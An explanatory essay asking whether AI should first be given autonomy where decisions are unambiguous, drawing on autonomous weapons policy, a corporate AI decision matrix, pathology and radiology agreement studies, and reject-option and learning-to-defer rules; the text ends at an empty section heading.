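# Should AI be given autonomy first where its decisions are unambiguous? Evidence from weapons, driverless cars and medicine

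## What does it mean to stage autonomy by ambiguity?

Staging autonomy by ambiguity means letting AI systems act on their own first where the right answer is clear, and keeping people in charge where it is not. Phalanx, a gun that US warships carry as an inner layer of defense against missiles that get past the fleet's other weapons, is at the clear end of the scale. According to the U.S. Navy, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at a threat, then assess the kill, all autonomously. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives an example from the ambiguous end, in which a soldier looks up at a figure in a second-story window who may be hanging laundry or getting ready to shoot. Someone could reasonably accept a navy letting Phalanx fire by itself and still might not want a machine to decide whether to shoot the person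 in the window.

Both are classification problems. A person or machine has to put a case into a category, such as missile or airliner, fighter or civilian, and an action depends on the answer. Outside war, a radiologist classifies a chest X-ray as healthy or diseased, and a driving system classifies the shape ahead as a plastic bag or a child. A case is clear when competent judges with the available information agree on the category. It is ambiguous when they disagree, or when that information can't settle the question. Measuring agreement is itself a hard problem. This definition doesn't take into account how much harm a mistake would do, and judges who agree can still be wrong.

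### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

Here, a system has autonomy when it is permitted to act on its own decision without a person approving that decision first. Even a very capable system can have no autonomy. For example, software that flags a suspicious scan for a doctor to read only advises, because the doctor makes the decision. A system acts under supervision when it goes ahead without approval while a person watches and can stop it. It acts alone when nobody is in a position to step in. Supervised systems are therefore still autonomous, although some people take "human oversight" to mean that a person approves each decision.

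The US military draws its lines in nearly the same places. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that specialists usually cite by its number, 3000.09, covers three kinds of weapon:

- An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype of this. It gives the operator a way to intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
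- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon can still do a great deal. It may find and track possible targets, point them out, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself in. What the operator keeps is the selection. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group under the directive, and a model of tank does not, so an operator who told a weapon to hit any tank of a given type would have handed over the choice. The whole scheme turns on who does the classifying. (The wording may change. As DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.)

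Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about humans "in the loop" or "on the loop." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates the first phrase with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with operator-supervised ones. Officials use the phrases loosely. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." That is hard to reconcile with the directive's glossary, unless "in the loop" includes anyone who activated the weapon.

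A system may be able to do more than it is permitted to do, as with Anduril's Altius drones. According to Just Security, they can recognize and track targets and could carry out a whole mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop." But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Its users reportedly run the hardware as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could support an autonomous one. This matters for any plan to stage autonomy because an institution can permit a system to do more without changing the machine, once somebody decides that the approval step is no longer worth the delay.

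Militaries let machines fire on their own in narrow settings long before anyone argued for doing so as a general policy on AI. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system, the Army's Patriot air-defense system and loitering munitions like the Israeli Harpy as weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets, under defined conditions, without a human pulling the trigger on each shot. Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, hunted radar transmitters.

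### A boundary and a ladder

Ramos defends a version of the proposal for war. He accepts that weapons which pick their own targets may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter and sensors can distinguish objects fairly easily. He rejects them in ground close combat. He argues that modern AI does well in settings that are structured, repeatable and rich in data, and that a street in a city at war is the opposite, with rubble, burned-out vehicles, civilians moving unpredictably, and an enemy trying to blend in. A child crouched at the roadside could be playing, hiding, hurt, or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from behavior, context and social cues. AI compares pixels with statistical patterns it has learned and returns a probability, which Ramos considers computation rather than judgment.

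Ramos disagrees with people such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who expect more data and computing power to close this gap. He thinks more data would help AI interpret a blurry image, but not understand what the person in it means to do. He would still use AI on the battlefield to combine sensor feeds and flag contradictions for the person who decides.

The argument depends most on this part, which has the least support. People also infer intent from what they see and hear, and a machine given the same cues might or might not learn to do it about as well. That is a question about performance, and calling one process judgment and the other computation does not answer it. It is much harder to dispute the practical observation that a system's success in a clean environment does not show that it can cope with a messy one.

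Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to management in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. They interviewed 27 executives at nine global companies and developed the AI Decision Matrix, which sorts a company's decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is "how clearly data determines the answer." Risk is what happens if the answer is wrong, including how hard the mistake is to undo. Their running example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents (programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) at work in early 2026.

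| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One New Zealand | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Building a list of customers for a marketing campaign | AI, while a person monitors patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | AI within guardrails; people handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Drafting campaign ideas | AI drafts; people choose and revise |
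| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity on the network | People, with AI analysis |

Roughly, an AI system is allowed to act on its own when the decision is clear, and people supervise it more or less closely depending on the risk. But risk can also be a reason not to let the system act alone, even when the decision is clear. Leaders at the company One New Zealand decided that it could never get a customer's price wrong, and they use that rule to decide which customer decisions to automate and which need a person. What a customer should pay is about as unambiguous as a business question gets, but the company is still wary because of the consequences of an error.

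Sebastian and colleagues also expect the arrangement to change. Marketing teams at One New Zealand review the customer lists that AI produces before they launch a campaign, and as the teams gain confidence "they may give it more autonomy." Ramos, by contrast, intends the boundary to stay fixed, however well the machines perform over the ocean. The matrix is closer to a series of steps, in which good performance leads to more permission. Strictly speaking, only the matrix is a plan for staging autonomy, although anyone who accepts Ramos's boundary today and expects better technology to shift it is also staging autonomy.

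Another difference is that Ramos sorts environments, while the matrix sorts types of decision. Either leaves hard cases inside the easy category, since a quiet stretch of sea can still contain a fishing boat. A hospital might prefer to sort case by case, letting software sign off the plainly normal X-rays and send the rest to a doctor. That is more precise, but if the software does the sorting, classifying an X-ray as clear-cut is already a decision that no person has approved.

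The matrix is modest evidence. It is a framework built from interviews, and the results reported with it are about speed and volume. The AI cut the time needed to build a customer list by 60 percent, and agents resolve more than 60 percent of the questions customers ask in the company's app. Sebastian and colleagues do not compare companies that handed over decisions in this order with companies that used another order. They do show that some people who run large organizations support the idea and found they needed a second scale.

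### Should ambiguity set the order?

The contrast between the gun and the window is persuasive partly because the two cases differ in more than ambiguity. The missile is a clear case, but it is also urgent, and it has nobody in it. The figure in the window is a person, and a soldier can sometimes wait, take cover or look again. The Department of Defense seems to have considered more than clarity when it decided which autonomous weapons could skip its most senior review. For instance, the exemption for defending bases and crewed ships covers supervised weapons that fire on equipment, not people, to stop attacks that are "time-critical" or that come in overwhelming numbers. That rule includes speed, the kind of target and the presence of a supervisor, but it does not mention ambiguity by name. Ambiguity may still be an unstated reason for the rule. Or the missile may be a good candidate for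 automation because a human would be too slow, and would remain one even if the case were rather less clear.

People also make mistakes in ambiguous cases. CNA (2018), a US defense research organization, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one incident, in an area with daily attacks, someone mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, after a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. These are roughly the kind of ambiguous cases that staging would leave to people. A case that is hard for a machine may be just as hard for a person, and then its ambiguity alone is no reason to prefer the person. The reason would have to be that people make fewer or less terrible errors, or that someone should be accountable for the result.

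Ramos's own worst day illustrates the problem. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst in Afghanistan, his platoon had radio intercepts of enemy fighters closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately took responsibility for the decision with his commander. Ramos tells the story to show how hard ground combat is, but by the definition above he faced a clear case, because the competent judges present agreed. A rule that gave machines autonomy in clear cases might have let them make this decision. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions could have changed the outcome, which suggests that there were grounds for doubt that nobody on the ridge could see.

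### Does the first stage create trust that the next has not earned?

Even if ambiguity is a sensible basis for the order, the plan could still go wrong in the step from one stage to the next. Suppose a machine handles the clear cases well for years. People grow comfortable with it, budgets and staffing come to depend on it, and someone cites its record to propose the next stage, although that record consists only of clear cases. Psychologically, this would be trust transfer, a change in trust on one task caused by seeing performance on another. Institutions can do something similar, regardless of how anyone feels, by accepting a track record as evidence for a job it never covered.

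Phalanx's role has expanded in this way. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships and their weapons, writes that it "has proven so successful that the Navy has adapted it for additional roles," among them defending bases on land against rockets and mortar shells. The current version can also counter helicopters, drones and small fast boats. The Navy added a new optical sensor for those jobs, so it did not rely on Phalanx's past success alone. An incoming mortar shell is not obviously more ambiguous than a missile, but a small boat is, since the people aboard might be attackers or might be fishing. Success against missiles, however many Phalanx intercepts, would not show whether a crew should leave the decision to fire on a boat to the gun.

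One New Zealand is moving in a similar direction. Its marketing teams first had agents draft content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from end to end. Sebastian and colleagues note that this moves the work from the low-risk to the high-risk part of the matrix and raises new governance questions. The company has also introduced progressively more "closed-loop automation" in its network, the area the matrix uses as its example of a decision for people to lead. There may be excellent reasons for both moves, but the next step should depend on how the agents perform on the decisions they are about to take over, rather than on the teams' "confidence".

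Keeping AI in an advisory role does not remove the difficulty. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* is an interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. The host says the real risk is less about killer drones than about "generals over-trusting their dashboards." A commander who approves whatever the screen recommends still formally makes the decision but no longer exercises judgment. If the commander learned to do this because the AI had a good record on clear cases, then the AI is in effect deciding ambiguous cases too, even though its official permission has not changed.

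Weapons, cars and medicine each offer a different way to test the idea of staging autonomy by ambiguity. Militaries have the longest experience of letting machines choose targets, and their enemies have strong reason to make ambiguous cases look clear. Driverless-car companies specify in advance the roads, weather and speeds their systems are meant to handle, so outsiders can check whether those limits separate easy driving from hard. In medicine, several doctors can read the same scan independently, so researchers can count how often they disagree.

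## What makes a classification problem ambiguous, and can it be measured?

A case can be hard to classify for at least four reasons. The available data may fit more than one category, as when a photograph of a dark spot on someone's skin could show a mole or a melanoma (perceptual ambiguity). People may know the facts but disagree about which category they fall under, or give different answers in different contexts (rule ambiguity). The case may be unlike any that the system's makers used to build and test it, though it may look easy to a person. Or an adversary may have arranged the evidence to make one thing look like another.

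When a case is hard to classify, engineers usually want more data, a better sensor or a better model. Whether any of these will work depends on why the case is hard.

| Source of difficulty | More data of the same kind | Better sensors | A better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual ambiguity | Helps up to a limit | Often remove it | Helps up to the same limit |
| Rule ambiguity | No | No | No, though it may apply a chosen reading more consistently |
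| Unfamiliar case | Little or no help if none of the data resemble the case | Sometimes help | Sometimes helps |
| Deception | Helps until the adversary adapts | Help until the adversary adapts | Helps until the adversary adapts |

### How much of the difficulty is in the data?

The limit on perceptual ambiguity has a name. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on given data. Suppose that 70 percent of the people whose photographs look exactly like this one have a mole, and 30 percent have a melanoma. Nobody who sees only the photograph can do better than to answer "mole" every time and be wrong in 30 percent of cases. (A doctor would order biopsies for all of them, because missing a melanoma is so much worse, but the Bayes error only counts mistakes.) Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft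 labels and calibration*, give the standard formula for two categories:

Bayes error = the average, over all cases, of min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability, given the data, that a case belongs to one of the two categories. If half of a clinic's photographs have a *p* of 0.99 and the other half a *p* of 0.7, the Bayes error is (0.01 + 0.3) / 2, or 15.5 percent. More examples and a better model can bring a system's error rate down toward that number but not below it. Biopsy results can lower the error rate further because they add information that the photographs don't contain.

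Nobody knows *p*, but one way to estimate it is to ask many people to classify the same case and treat the minority's share of the votes as the unavoidable error. Ushio and colleagues show how this can go wrong with CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. About fifty people classified each picture at a size of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the official labels in effect go back to the full-size originals. On a two-category version of the test, the votes imply a Bayes error higher than the 0.05 percent error rate of an actual neural network. That estimate must be too high, because no classifier can do better than the Bayes error. People disagreed about pictures that still held enough information for the network to classify them correctly. So competent judges can disagree about a case even when the data leave almost no doubt about the answer, and a better model does help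 with such cases.

Small panels cause the opposite mistake. If 60 percent of all radiologists would call an X-ray diseased, two picked at random will still agree 52 percent of the time, and the X-ray will then look like a clear case. Five will all agree about 9 percent of the time. A hospital that sorts its X-rays by whether two doctors agreed will classify too many as clear.

### Uncertainty that more data won't remove

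Machine-learning researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities, as with the 70–30 photograph. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, as with an unfamiliar case. *JUCAL* points out that people can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring something extra about each case, for example with a biopsy. It is still called "irreducible" because, on the textbook view, more data can remove only epistemic uncertainty.

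The textbook view is also wrong that collecting more data will always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a counterexample involving two locations, A and B. All the training data come from A, where every label is a coin flip. At B, the label depends entirely on a hidden fact that has no effect at A. A system predicting a label at B has even odds of being right, whether it has seen ten observations from A or ten million, but a single observation from B is enough to determine the label. By the field's standard measure, this uncertainty is entirely epistemic, yet no amount of data from A reduces it. Whether new data help depends on where they come from. A hospital whose software has learned only from adults might gain a lot from a few hundred X-rays of newborns but very little from another million of adults.

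It would help if the software could at least detect that a newborn is unfamiliar. A common method is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Young proves that in one idealized kind of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change. In another, the disagreement comes mostly from the random settings the networks started with. Real training falls somewhere between the two, so the method may still catch some unfamiliar cases. But the networks can also all give the same confident answer when their training provides no basis for it.

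Institutions also can't count on software to identify which kind of uncertainty it has. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, discusses evidence that aleatoric estimators detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and that epistemic estimators predict disagreement among human labelers about as well as aleatoric ones. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces part of the confusion to researchers using two words for more than two concepts. The distinction is still useful for thinking about why a case is hard, but much less useful for measuring uncertainty.

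### Disputed rules and deliberate deception

Neither kind of uncertainty covers rule ambiguity very well, because there may be no hidden fact to learn. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish two forms of it. A word can have several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, or one meaning with a blurry edge, like "tall." In their example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue, to comply with a law against books depicting "sex acts." Giving the model the full text of every book would not have settled what counts as depicting a sex act. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that a language model will pick one of several legitimate readings, and that its confident answer will hide that there was a choice.

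People can make a rule less ambiguous by rewriting it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two methods from law, revising unclear rules and telling whoever applies them to follow a set method of interpretation. On 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, both methods made a panel of AI models significantly more consistent in judging whether a response complied with a rule. However, the models could all consistently apply a reading that many people reject. Making rules clearer also has disadvantages. He and colleagues note that legislators sometimes leave wording open because they couldn't otherwise agree, or because they can't foresee the circumstances.

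Deception poses a different kind of difficulty because an adversary can adapt to the classifier. An army might put out inflatable tanks to draw fire, then add heaters if infrared sensors expose them by their lack of engine heat. The Bayes error doesn't account for this, because it assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. An adversary who learns which cases a system treats as clear has a strong incentive to produce more of them. Measures based on disagreement also miss a good decoy, because all the judges agree that it is real and the model is confident.

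### Measuring agreement

For the other kinds of difficulty, the usual approach is to have several people judge the same cases and see how often they agree. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two doctors who each call half of all X-rays diseased would agree on half of them if they were guessing. If they agree on 90 out of 100, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. If they agree on only 60, it is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2, because 60 percent agreement is only a little better than guessing.

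Chance agreement is often well above 50 percent. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three AI models sorted grading criteria into three types and agreed 80 percent of the time. Because they put most criteria in the same type, they would have agreed 65 percent of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.43 (in a version for more than two raters). Chance agreement can be even higher when a disease is rare. Two doctors who each call 95 percent of X-rays normal would agree on 90.5 percent of them by chance, so if they agreed on 90 percent, their kappa would be slightly below zero. High agreement on mostly normal X-rays is therefore weak evidence that doctors can agree on the abnormal ones.

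Kappa can vary widely within one profession. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa was between 0.60 and 0.79 for the most reliable diagnoses and below 0.20 for the least reliable. Major depression scored 0.28. But kappa describes a whole batch of cases, so it doesn't show which ones are clear enough to hand over to AI.

The best-known study to examine this more closely is *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015). Three leading specialists independently diagnosed 240 breast biopsies, then met to settle the ones they disagreed about. Then 115 practicing pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 of the biopsies from one slide per case, producing 6,900 diagnoses to compare with the specialists'.

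| Panel's diagnosis | Cases | Readings that matched | Readings more serious than the panel's | Readings less serious than the panel's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 13% | n/a |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it) | 72 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 73 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | n/a | 4% |

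The same pathologists, doing the same task, agreed with the panel on nearly all the invasive cancers and about half of the atypia. On one atypia slide, 9 of 27 pathologists saw benign tissue, 13 saw atypia and 5 saw carcinoma in situ. Breast pathology includes both clear and ambiguous decisions, so any rule that treats it as a single decision will be wrong about many of the cases.

Sorting by diagnosis is harder than the table suggests, because a pathologist doesn't know the panel's category in advance. The participants gave 2,658 readings of "benign without atypia," and for about a third of those the panel had chosen something more serious. The share would be lower in ordinary practice, since Elmore and colleagues deliberately included far more atypia than a normal caseload holds. Still, a benign reading alone doesn't make a case clear. The pathologists had some sense of when they might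 be wrong, as they matched the panel 79 percent of the time when they felt confident and 60 percent when they didn't.

The study conditions probably made the disagreement look worse than it is in a clinic, where a pathologist can examine more slides or ask a colleague. The participants also worked without shared definitions, which suggests that the disagreement had more than one cause. Some may have missed features on the slide. Others may have seen the same cells but classified them differently, because breast tissue varies along a continuum from benign to malignant and pathologists have to choose where to divide it. A better microscope would not resolve these differences in classification.

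### Does a model's confidence track human disagreement?

If a model were less confident about cases on which people disagree, it could abstain and pass those cases on, which would make it much easier to let AI decide the clear ones. Recent results are mixed, and the most pessimistic ones need careful reading.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image-recognition networks with human votes on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10H) and of facial expressions. The rank correlation between a network's uncertainty and human disagreement, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was between 0.24 and 0.35 for the objects and between 0.41 and 0.55 for the faces. All eight networks gave the same answer for 93 percent of the object pictures on which people were unanimous and for 78 percent of those on which people split. Singh and Pakrashi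 call it a critical failure when only the humans disagree.

That seems too strong for the objects. With about fifty people voting, a single dissent or slip counts as a split, and average disagreement was low. People split on 5,044 pictures where the networks were unanimous, and the networks got 8 of those wrong. Keeping people in charge of those pictures would have made the results worse. Of the 1,195 face photographs where people split and the networks were unanimous, the networks' answer differed from the most popular human answer on 103, or about 9 percent. It is less obvious what counts as an error here, because if seven people see surprise and three see fear, the majority may or may not be right about the face.

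Language models vary greatly in how much their confidence falls when humans disagree. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) asked three small models to score educational assessments and state their confidence. All three were less confident when human scorers had disagreed. Claude Haiku's average confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.83, which might be enough to be useful. Gemini Lite's fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, which would have given a school very little indication of which assessments were ambiguous. Larger models are not necessarily better in this respect. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, larger models were more confident than smaller ones when they chose a label that no human annotator had chosen.

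Training may be part of the cause, because most training data attach one label to each example, which gives a model no reason to learn that people disagreed. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked language models to predict how people would divide over hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot answers. They tested 60 setups on five datasets. Models that had learned to reason on problems with one checkable answer did worse than ordinary chat models. On the most divisive examples, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the real split in only 18 percent of comparisons. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions. These models are old by now, but better ones could have the same weakness if their training still rewards a single right answer.

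Researchers have begun to train and test models on predicting disagreement between annotators directly. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams had to predict the spread of labels for each item and each annotator's label. This is more sensible than hoping that a model's confidence will match the level of disagreement, but it requires several people's judgments of the same item, which most datasets don't include.

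Even with such judgments, ambiguous cases can be hard to spot in advance. In HealthBench, a test of medical AI, physicians judged whether a model's answer to a health question met a given standard, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict these disagreements from features such as the length and wording of the text. Their best attempt scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 in earlier work on grading diabetic eye disease from images. They found that missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Perhaps physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good answer should mention this. If so, counting disagreements will miss some of the ambiguity that matters most.

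### Where agreement misleads

Judges can also agree on a wrong answer. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of neural network to diagnose skin lesions and found 823 images that every network got wrong. Random errors would have produced about three at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right. They were correct on 66.2 percent of the images the networks had got right (a kappa of 0.61 against the true labels) and 29.6 percent of those the networks had got wrong (a kappa of 0.08). The 190 images included 58 melanomas, and a majority of the dermatologists judged 18 of them to be harmless moles.

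Blurred photographs explain part of this, and the dermatologists could not examine the patients. The reference labels come mostly from biopsies, which are better evidence than a photograph, though *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that even pathologists reading skin biopsies agree only moderately. The result still weakens the case for treating agreement as a safety check. Five networks trained on the same images do not give independent opinions, and a dermatologist who looks at the same misleading photograph may add less protection than a hospital expects. Ramos's platoon in Khowst had the same problem when every report pointed to the wrong location.

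A case that is clear to people may also be unclear to a machine. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three radiologists and several general-purpose AI models on 500 chest X-rays, scoring them against the majority label from five other radiologists. One task was to say whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube. On X-rays where the five had agreed unanimously, the three radiologists were right 98 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3 only 72 percent. A hospital that gave Gemini 3 this task because doctors find it easy could therefore expect far more errors on such X-rays than its doctors would make.

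On the X-rays where the five had split three to two, the gap narrowed to five points, with the radiologists at 67 percent and Gemini 3 at 62. Across all the conditions in the test, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 95 percent on unanimous cases to 63 percent on three-to-two splits. A drop of roughly this size follows from arithmetic alone, because if 60 percent of radiologists favor a label, the next radiologist has about a 60 percent chance of choosing it. Since a coin flip would score 50 percent, scores on ambiguous cases are close together, and a weak system can look nearly as good as a strong one.

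Those scores also depend on whose answer counts as correct. A system that always sides with the three radiologists scores 100 percent and one that always sides with the two scores zero, but the votes alone can't establish that the three were right. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes a similar point about classifying bone marrow cells, on which trained pathologists differ. A system with 94 percent accuracy matches the pathologists' labels 94 percent of the time, but it may be right about the patient more or less often than that.

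Later evidence can sometimes settle a disagreement. A biopsy, or the patient's health over the next few years, can show that the two dissenters were right. Elmore and colleagues concede that they have no evidence that their expert panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' diagnoses do, but in principle someone could find out. No follow-up study can settle a dispute that is purely about how to read a rule, such as whether a library book depicted a sex act. Anyone who reports how accurately a system screens books has therefore already decided whose reading of the law is right.

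## When is it right to let AI decide the clear cases first?

If a case has a right answer, the choice between letting AI decide it and passing it to a person is largely a question of cost. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which are often faded or smudged. Such a machine can name a character, or reject it and leave it to a clerk. Naming it costs nothing unless the machine is wrong, while rejecting it always takes up the clerk's time. On average, then:

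cost of deciding = probability of an error × cost of an error

cost of referring = cost of a referral

Referring is cheaper when

probability of an error > cost of a referral / cost of an error

Under Chow's rule, if misreading a check costs a bank $10 on average and a clerk's glance costs 50 cents, the machine should reject any character it has more than a 5 percent chance of getting wrong. A lower threshold means fewer errors but more work for the clerk, a trade-off Chow analyzed in a later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

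With two categories, the probability of an error is min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the same quantity that goes into the Bayes error. Chow's rule is therefore an exact version of staging by perceptual ambiguity. AI decides the cases where *p* is close to 0 or 1, and people decide the ones in the middle. The estimate of *p* doesn't have to be very precise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a referral that is a fifth as bad as an error. The machine then decides a case itself if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right, whether the figure is 88 or 96. But the estimate does have to be on the correct side of 80 percent. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best policy when a system's probabilities are wrong.

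### When the person can be wrong too

Chow's rule gives a referral a fixed price, as if the clerk's own mistakes didn't depend on the character. That is reasonable for a smudged digit. It is a poor assumption for breast biopsies with atypia, where practicing pathologists matched the expert panel only about half the time. Sending a case to a fallible person costs more than that person's time:

cost of referring = cost of a referral + person's probability of an error × cost of an error

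Comparing this with the cost of letting AI decide gives a new rule, which is to refer when

AI's probability of an error − person's probability of an error > cost of a referral / cost of an error

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state this rule in a general form in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. They write that a system should defer on cases that are ambiguous "in a way that favors the expert," and note that leaving out the person's errors gives Chow's original version. The two versions can disagree about a case. Suppose a referral is a twentieth as bad as an error. Under the general rule, AI should keep a very ambiguous X-ray if it has a 30 percent chance of getting it wrong and the radiologist has a 28 percent chance. But it should refer a fairly clear X-ray if its own chance of error is 8 percent and the radiologist's is 1 percent.

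Researchers build such systems with a method called learning to defer. They train a system on the correct answers and a person's past answers to the same cases, so that it learns to predict whether it or the person is more likely to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes an early method that lets engineers give less weight to the training examples the person got right, so that the system concentrates on the ones the person got wrong. A system trained this way could specialize in the cases people find hard, which is nearly the reverse of giving AI the clear cases first.

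### A thousand cases

An imaginary hospital has 1,000 X-rays, of which 800 are clear and 200 are ambiguous. AI gets 0.5 percent of the clear ones and 20 percent of the ambiguous ones wrong. The hospital's radiologists get 1 percent of the clear ones and 15 percent of the ambiguous ones wrong. The second column of results uses the same numbers, except that the radiologists get 25 percent of the ambiguous X-rays wrong.

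| Who decides | Errors if people get 15% of ambiguous cases wrong | Errors if people get 25% of ambiguous cases wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 8 + 30 = 38 | 8 + 50 = 58 |
| AI decides everything | 4 + 40 = 44 | 4 + 40 = 44 |
| Staging: AI decides clear cases, people decide ambiguous ones | 4 + 30 = 34 | 4 + 50 = 54 |
| Reverse: people decide clear cases, AI decides ambiguous ones | 8 + 40 = 48 | 8 + 40 = 48 |

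With the first set of numbers, staging is best, even though AI makes more mistakes overall than people do. With the second set, it comes third, behind an arrangement that nobody proposes. The two sets differ only in how well people read the X-rays. Ignoring the cost of people's time, the best policy changes as soon as their error rate on the ambiguous cases exceeds AI's 20 percent.

Staging also depends on AI being better than people at the clear cases. If AI got 2 percent of them wrong, staging would produce 46 errors, and the hospital would do better to leave every case to its radiologists. Real systems can fall short on clear cases, as Gemini 3 did when it looked for support devices on X-rays that radiologists found easy.

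In the first column, referring 200 cases prevents 10 errors compared with AI deciding everything, or one error for every 20 referrals. That is worthwhile if an error costs more than 20 times as much as a referral, as the rule implies when error rates are five percentage points apart. Compared with people deciding everything, staging prevents only four errors, but it saves 800 readings. For many institutions, saving labor would be the main attraction, and they might well choose staging even if it led to slightly more errors.

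Real cases don't divide neatly into clear and unclear ones. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Individual doctors made errors on about 5.5 percent of the photographs and an algorithm on about 4 percent. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 percent of the photographs, but far more than its average on a small set. Raghu and colleagues estimated how likely the doctors and the algorithm were to misread each photograph, and gave the algorithm the ones where its advantage was largest. The best division reduced the error rate to about 3.5 percent, lower than if the whole task had been automated. Some of the improvement came from using the time that automation freed to have more doctors look at each remaining photograph.

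These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The ranking method is still right in principle. It often resembles staging by ambiguity, because a photograph that AI almost never gets wrong is usually clear. The two methods differ on cases that are hard for both people and AI. Staging by ambiguity sends all of these to people, while the method of Raghu and colleagues does so only if people do better than AI.

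Most institutions don't know their staff's error rate on each kind of case, so they can't apply the rule exactly, but a rough estimate may be good enough. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which analyzes one model handing cases to another, shows that the penalty for sending a case to the wrong model grows with the difference between the two models' error rates. A misjudgment therefore matters little when the error rates are close, but it matters a great deal when an unfamiliar case goes to a system that is nearly always wrong about such cases.

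### Can the system tell which cases to keep?

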